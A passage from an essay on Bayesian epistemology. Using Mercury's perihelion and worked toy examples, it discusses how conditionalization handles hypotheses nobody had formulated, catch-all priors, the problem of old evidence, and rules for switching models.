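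If general relativity is added with a prior of zero, the other two credences are still 0.8 and 0.2. The theory makes the observed excess very probable, but zero times any likelihood is zero. An astronomer who has rejected general relativity outright and one who has never heard of it will therefore make the same forecasts from the same data. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) write in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that the standard Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis that someone formulates later "is and will always remain 0".

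The two astronomers differ in ways the calculation leaves out. People had considered Hall's law and rejected it. They knew what it predicted and could have said in advance which measurements of the other planets would make them reconsider it. Nobody in 1900 could have said which measurements would make them take general relativity seriously.

The two also need different remedies. Someone who gave general relativity a credence of zero has to raise it, which conditionalization does not allow. Someone who never considered it has to form a credence for the first time, and Lin points out that conditionalization applies only to revising credences a person already has. The second person still faces a difficulty, because the old credences already add up to 1. Some of them must fall to make room for the new one, but there is no new evidence to lower them.

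Solomonoff's prior would have given general relativity a nonzero probability from the start, because a program can use the theory to calculate orbits. But nobody can compute the prior's predictions, so astronomers need a method that works with a short list of theories.

### Two remedies that keep the list fixed

The measurements of Mercury were uncertain. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) gives the successive estimates of the excess as 38.3, 41.24 and 43.03 arcseconds. Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence might therefore seem to suit the case. But if H has a prior of zero, its probability is zero both given E and given that E is false, so whatever credence q the observation gives to E, the new probability of H is

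q × 0 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0.

In Jeffrey's own example, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, notes that the person must already have considered these colours before the rule can apply. If the cloth is brown and the person never considered brown, a better look only shifts probability among green, blue and violet, which are all wrong.

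Popper and Rényi defined conditional probabilities that allow learning from evidence that had probability zero. These do not help either, because they too cover only the propositions already on the list.

### Leaving room for something else

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding to the list a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the others is true. An astronomer might assign a probability of 0.6 to unseen matter, 0.3 to an altered law and 0.1 to the catch-all. This obeys Cromwell's rule, since the astronomer is no longer certain that one of the two named theories is right.

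The weakness of the catch-all is that it makes no definite predictions. To update on Mercury's excess, the astronomer needs to know how probable an excess of 43 arcseconds is if the explanation is something nobody has thought of. Call this unknown likelihood x. The credence in unseen matter after the observation is then

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1x).

The probability of unseen matter is 0.8 if x is 0 and about 0.1 if x is 1. The ratio of unseen matter to an altered law is 4 to 1 whatever x is, because x cancels, but the astronomer cannot say how probable either is. Shimony himself advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior.

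Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn Shimony's idea into a set of rules called open-minded Bayesianism. In one version, a person carries the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood through every calculation as symbols. In a second, the person drops the catch-all and gives only credences that assume one of the listed theories is true. A hybrid version uses only the listed theories for ordinary updating and brings back the catch-all when somebody proposes a new theory. The new theory then takes part of the catch-all's prior, and the old theories' probabilities keep the same ratios to one another.

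Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, so the likelihood ratio is 20⁵, or 3.2 million to one, in favour of a careless kitchen. She then realises that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she moves a prior of only one in a thousand from the catch-all to this explanation and splits the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen, its probability among the three listed explanations is 86%, even though she has tested no more dishes.

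### Scoring a new theory on old data

The same procedure works for Mercury. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 1915 general relativity gets 0.02 of the catch-all's 0.10 and gives the known excess a probability of 0.9, to allow for measurement error.

| | Prior | Probability of the known excess | Credence before 1915 | Credence once general relativity is listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen matter | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
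| Altered law of gravity | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| General relativity | 0.02 | 0.9 | not listed | 0.55 |

The credences in the last two columns assume that one of the listed theories is true. Without that assumption, the calculation must also include the remaining catch-all of 0.08, and the credence in general relativity could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.55, depending on x.

General relativity begins with about 2% of the credence in the three theories and ends with 55%, solely because of an observation that everyone already accepted. This agrees with how physicists judged the theory, but strict conditionalization does not permit it. By 1915 the excess was old news, so an astronomer's credence in it was already 1. Its probability given general relativity was then also 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

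P(relativity | excess) = 1 × P(relativity) / 1 = P(relativity).

On this calculation, Mercury's orbit gives the theory no support. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed this out in 1980, and it became known as the problem of old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from a related problem that John Earman raised. Einstein became more confident in his theory after a calculation, without any new observation, but conditionalization seems to forbid any change in confidence without new evidence.

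One reply is that Einstein did learn a logical fact, that his theory implies the excess, and could conditionalize on it. This requires him to have been uncertain about a logical truth, but the usual axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. Earman also imagined a physics student for whom the reply fails. The first thing she hears about general relativity is that it explains Mercury's orbit. She forms a credence in the new theory and lowers her credence in Newton's, but she was never uncertain about the logical fact, so she cannot have conditionalized on it.

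Open-minded Bayesianism handles the student's case more naturally. Her credence in Newton's theory falls because the list has grown, while the ratios among the older theories stay the same. But it gives up the rule that credences change only through evidence.

It also requires a number that nobody had at the time, the prior that general relativity would have deserved before anyone measured Mercury's excess. The result is sensitive to this prior, and lowering it from 0.02 to 0.002 would leave general relativity with a posterior probability of 0.11. Someone who chooses the prior in 1915 already knows that the theory fits and may set it higher for that reason, which would count the same evidence twice.

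In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested a preliminary version of general relativity on Mercury and found only 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept quiet about the result and kept working on the theory for two more years. But Janssen and Renn report that in a letter of November 1915 he listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for abandoning that version. Unlike Hall, Einstein did not adjust a number to fit Mercury's orbit, but the orbit did help determine which theory he proposed.

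### Newcomers that fit the past too well

Earman worried that later theories would get ever smaller shares of the catch-all until they had no real chance. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that the greater danger is giving later theories too large a share. They proved that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules can lose the usual guarantee that forecasts approach the true probabilities, even after the true hypothesis is on the list.

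A simplified version of their counterexample, with invented numbers, uses a fair coin. The observer assigns a prior of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair and 0.1 to the catch-all.

1. After six tosses, somebody proposes that those six results were inevitable and that the next toss has a 90% chance of heads. The observer gives this newcomer half the catch-all, 0.05.
2. The newcomer gives the six results a probability of 1. The fair-coin hypothesis gives them 1/64. The odds are therefore 0.05 to 0.9/64, or about 3.6 to 1 in favour of the newcomer.
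3. The forecast for heads jumps from 0.5 to 0.81.
4. After the next toss, the newcomer treats the coin as fair. But six tosses later somebody proposes another hypothesis, which makes all twelve results inevitable and again gives the next toss a 90% chance of heads. It gets half of what remains in the catch-all, and so on forever.

Each new hypothesis gets a smaller prior than the last, but it also fits six more results that were improbable under every rival. It then outweighs all the other hypotheses combined, so the forecast rises above 0.8 after every sixth toss and never settles at 0.5. The new hypotheses have the same unfair advantage as the cubics tailored to three points of an unknown function.

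If people eventually stop proposing new hypotheses, the guarantee still holds. But nobody can be sure that they will stop, because people don't know when they have found the truth.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's "forward-looking" repair changes the likelihood assigned to a new hypothesis for past data. Whatever the hypothesis implies about those data, the observer uses the probability that their own successive forecasts gave the data. The hypothesis therefore enters with exactly its share of the prior and gains or loses probability only through later results. In the coin example, the first new hypothesis enters at about 5%, and the forecast moves only from 0.50 to 0.52. The catch-all can give new hypotheses at most 0.1 in total, which limits their influence. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, once the true hypothesis is on the list, forecasts for the next observation almost surely approach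 the true probabilities. They leave open whether this holds for forecasts about the whole future.

The drawback is that a new theory gains no support from explaining what people already knew. In the Mercury example, general relativity would enter at 0.02, against a combined 0.90 for its two rivals, and stay there until new evidence arrived. To match their combined probability, it would need evidence 45 times as probable under general relativity as under the others. A forward-looking Bayesian could have counted the bending of starlight by the Sun, which Arthur Eddington's expeditions measured in 1919. But Wenmackers and Romeijn designed their method so that old evidence could also support a new theory.

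I think neither rule can be right for every case, because each treats general relativity and the contrived coin hypotheses alike, one generously and the other harshly. These hypotheses differ in how much they were shaped by the data they explain, and neither rule takes that into account.

### Replacing a model that fails

Scientists usually look for new hypotheses when the existing ones fit badly, and a common statistical practice is to check for bad fit deliberately. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) recommend building a model, fitting it by Bayes' rule and then trying to find where it fails. The main tool is the posterior predictive check, in which the statistician simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. If the real data look unlike nearly all the simulations, the statistician changes the model.

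Such a check needs no rival theory, so an astronomer who had never heard of general relativity could still see that something was wrong. The Newtonian model with the known planets predicts an advance of 5,557.18 arcseconds, and the observed figure differs from this by about 45 times the uncertainty in the difference.

However, the check does not show what is wrong. The orbit of Uranus had also failed to fit, and astronomers resolved that by adding a planet and keeping Newton's law. The check also does not show when to give up a theory. Einstein kept his preliminary theory when it explained only 18 of the missing arcseconds, and Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational. They think that a prediction of 1,800 arcseconds would have decisively refuted the theory, but that explaining less than half of the excess was only disappointing.

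Gelman and Shalizi object to the view that science only updates the probabilities of competing models, because it has encouraged researchers to compare models without checking any of them. Their practice departs further from conditionalization than open-minded Bayesianism does, because when a statistician replaces a model, the new credences need not preserve even the ratios among the old ones. *Cromwell's principle idealized under the theory of large deviations* adds that checking a model makes sense only if one assigns a positive prior probability to its being wrong, since Bayes' theorem cannot revise a certainty.

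*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) gives an exact rule for when to switch priors. The agent has a current prior and also a "prior over priors", which says how plausible each possible prior is. If the news had a probability above some threshold under the current prior, the agent conditionalizes as usual. Otherwise, the agent updates the prior over priors on the news, picks the prior that is now most probable, and continues with it.

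In the example of the urn of ten balls, suppose an onlooker uses prior A, under which exactly five balls are red, and gives A, B and C weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 in the prior over priors. The threshold is 1%. The first five balls are red, and each of these draws had a probability of at least 1/6 under prior A, so the onlooker keeps it. The sixth ball is also red, which had a probability of zero. Six reds had a probability of 1/7 under prior B and 1/64 under prior C, so the onlooker switches to B and forecasts another red with probability 7/8. A strict Bayesian who held only prior A would have reached 0/0 when updating on the sixth ball.

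The drawback is that the onlooker's beliefs can depend on how the evidence is divided up. If the onlooker sees the first five balls all at once, prior A gives five reds a probability of 1/252, which is below the threshold. The onlooker then switches to B and gives a sixth red a probability of 6/7, whereas seeing the same balls one at a time would have left that probability at zero. Under strict conditionalization, the division of the evidence makes no difference. Ortoleva replaces this kind of consistency over time with a weaker requirement.

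The harm this does depends on how often the agent switches. Jonathan Weinstein's *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2010) shows that someone who abandons a failed model but is otherwise almost always Bayesian is open only to small Dutch books. Bervoets, Faure and Renou's *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2024) proves that some non-Bayesian rules can do better than strict updating when the truth is missing from the list.

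Ortoleva's rule would not have produced general relativity, though. The onlooker could switch to prior B only because the prior over priors already included B. The rule can give probability to a possibility that the agent's current prior excludes, but not to one that the agent has never represented.

### Where the possibilities come from

Wu argues that this limit applies to updating in general. Conditionalization changes the probabilities of propositions that a learner already understands, but it does not explain how the learner came to understand them. Wu's main example is causation. A person can become more confident that one event causes another, but this does not explain how the person acquired the idea of a cause. Hume traced the idea to a feeling, the mind's habitual movement from one event to the one that usually follows. Whether Hume was right is a separate question, which Wu treats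 as open.

The strongest counterexamples are programs that learn their own priors. A model by Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum learns from several categories how much their features vary, and uses this to learn a new category faster. Wu accepts that this is real learning, and that one task's prior can come from another task's evidence. But the model starts with objects, categories and features that already have a meaning. Adding a higher level shifts the question to that level's assumptions.

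This argument limits what a catch-all can do. Le Verrier could have set aside 10% for "something else", but he could not have assigned any of it to general relativity, because he had no way to state the theory. Even Einstein had to acquire the mathematics he needed to write it down. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Galina Weinstein, 2022) describes how, from 1912, his former schoolmate Marcel Grossmann, a professor of mathematics in Zurich, supplied him with these tools. Wu does not present the argument as an objection to conditionalization as a rule for revising credences, and it is not one, because a rule can be correct without explaining where its user's concepts come from.
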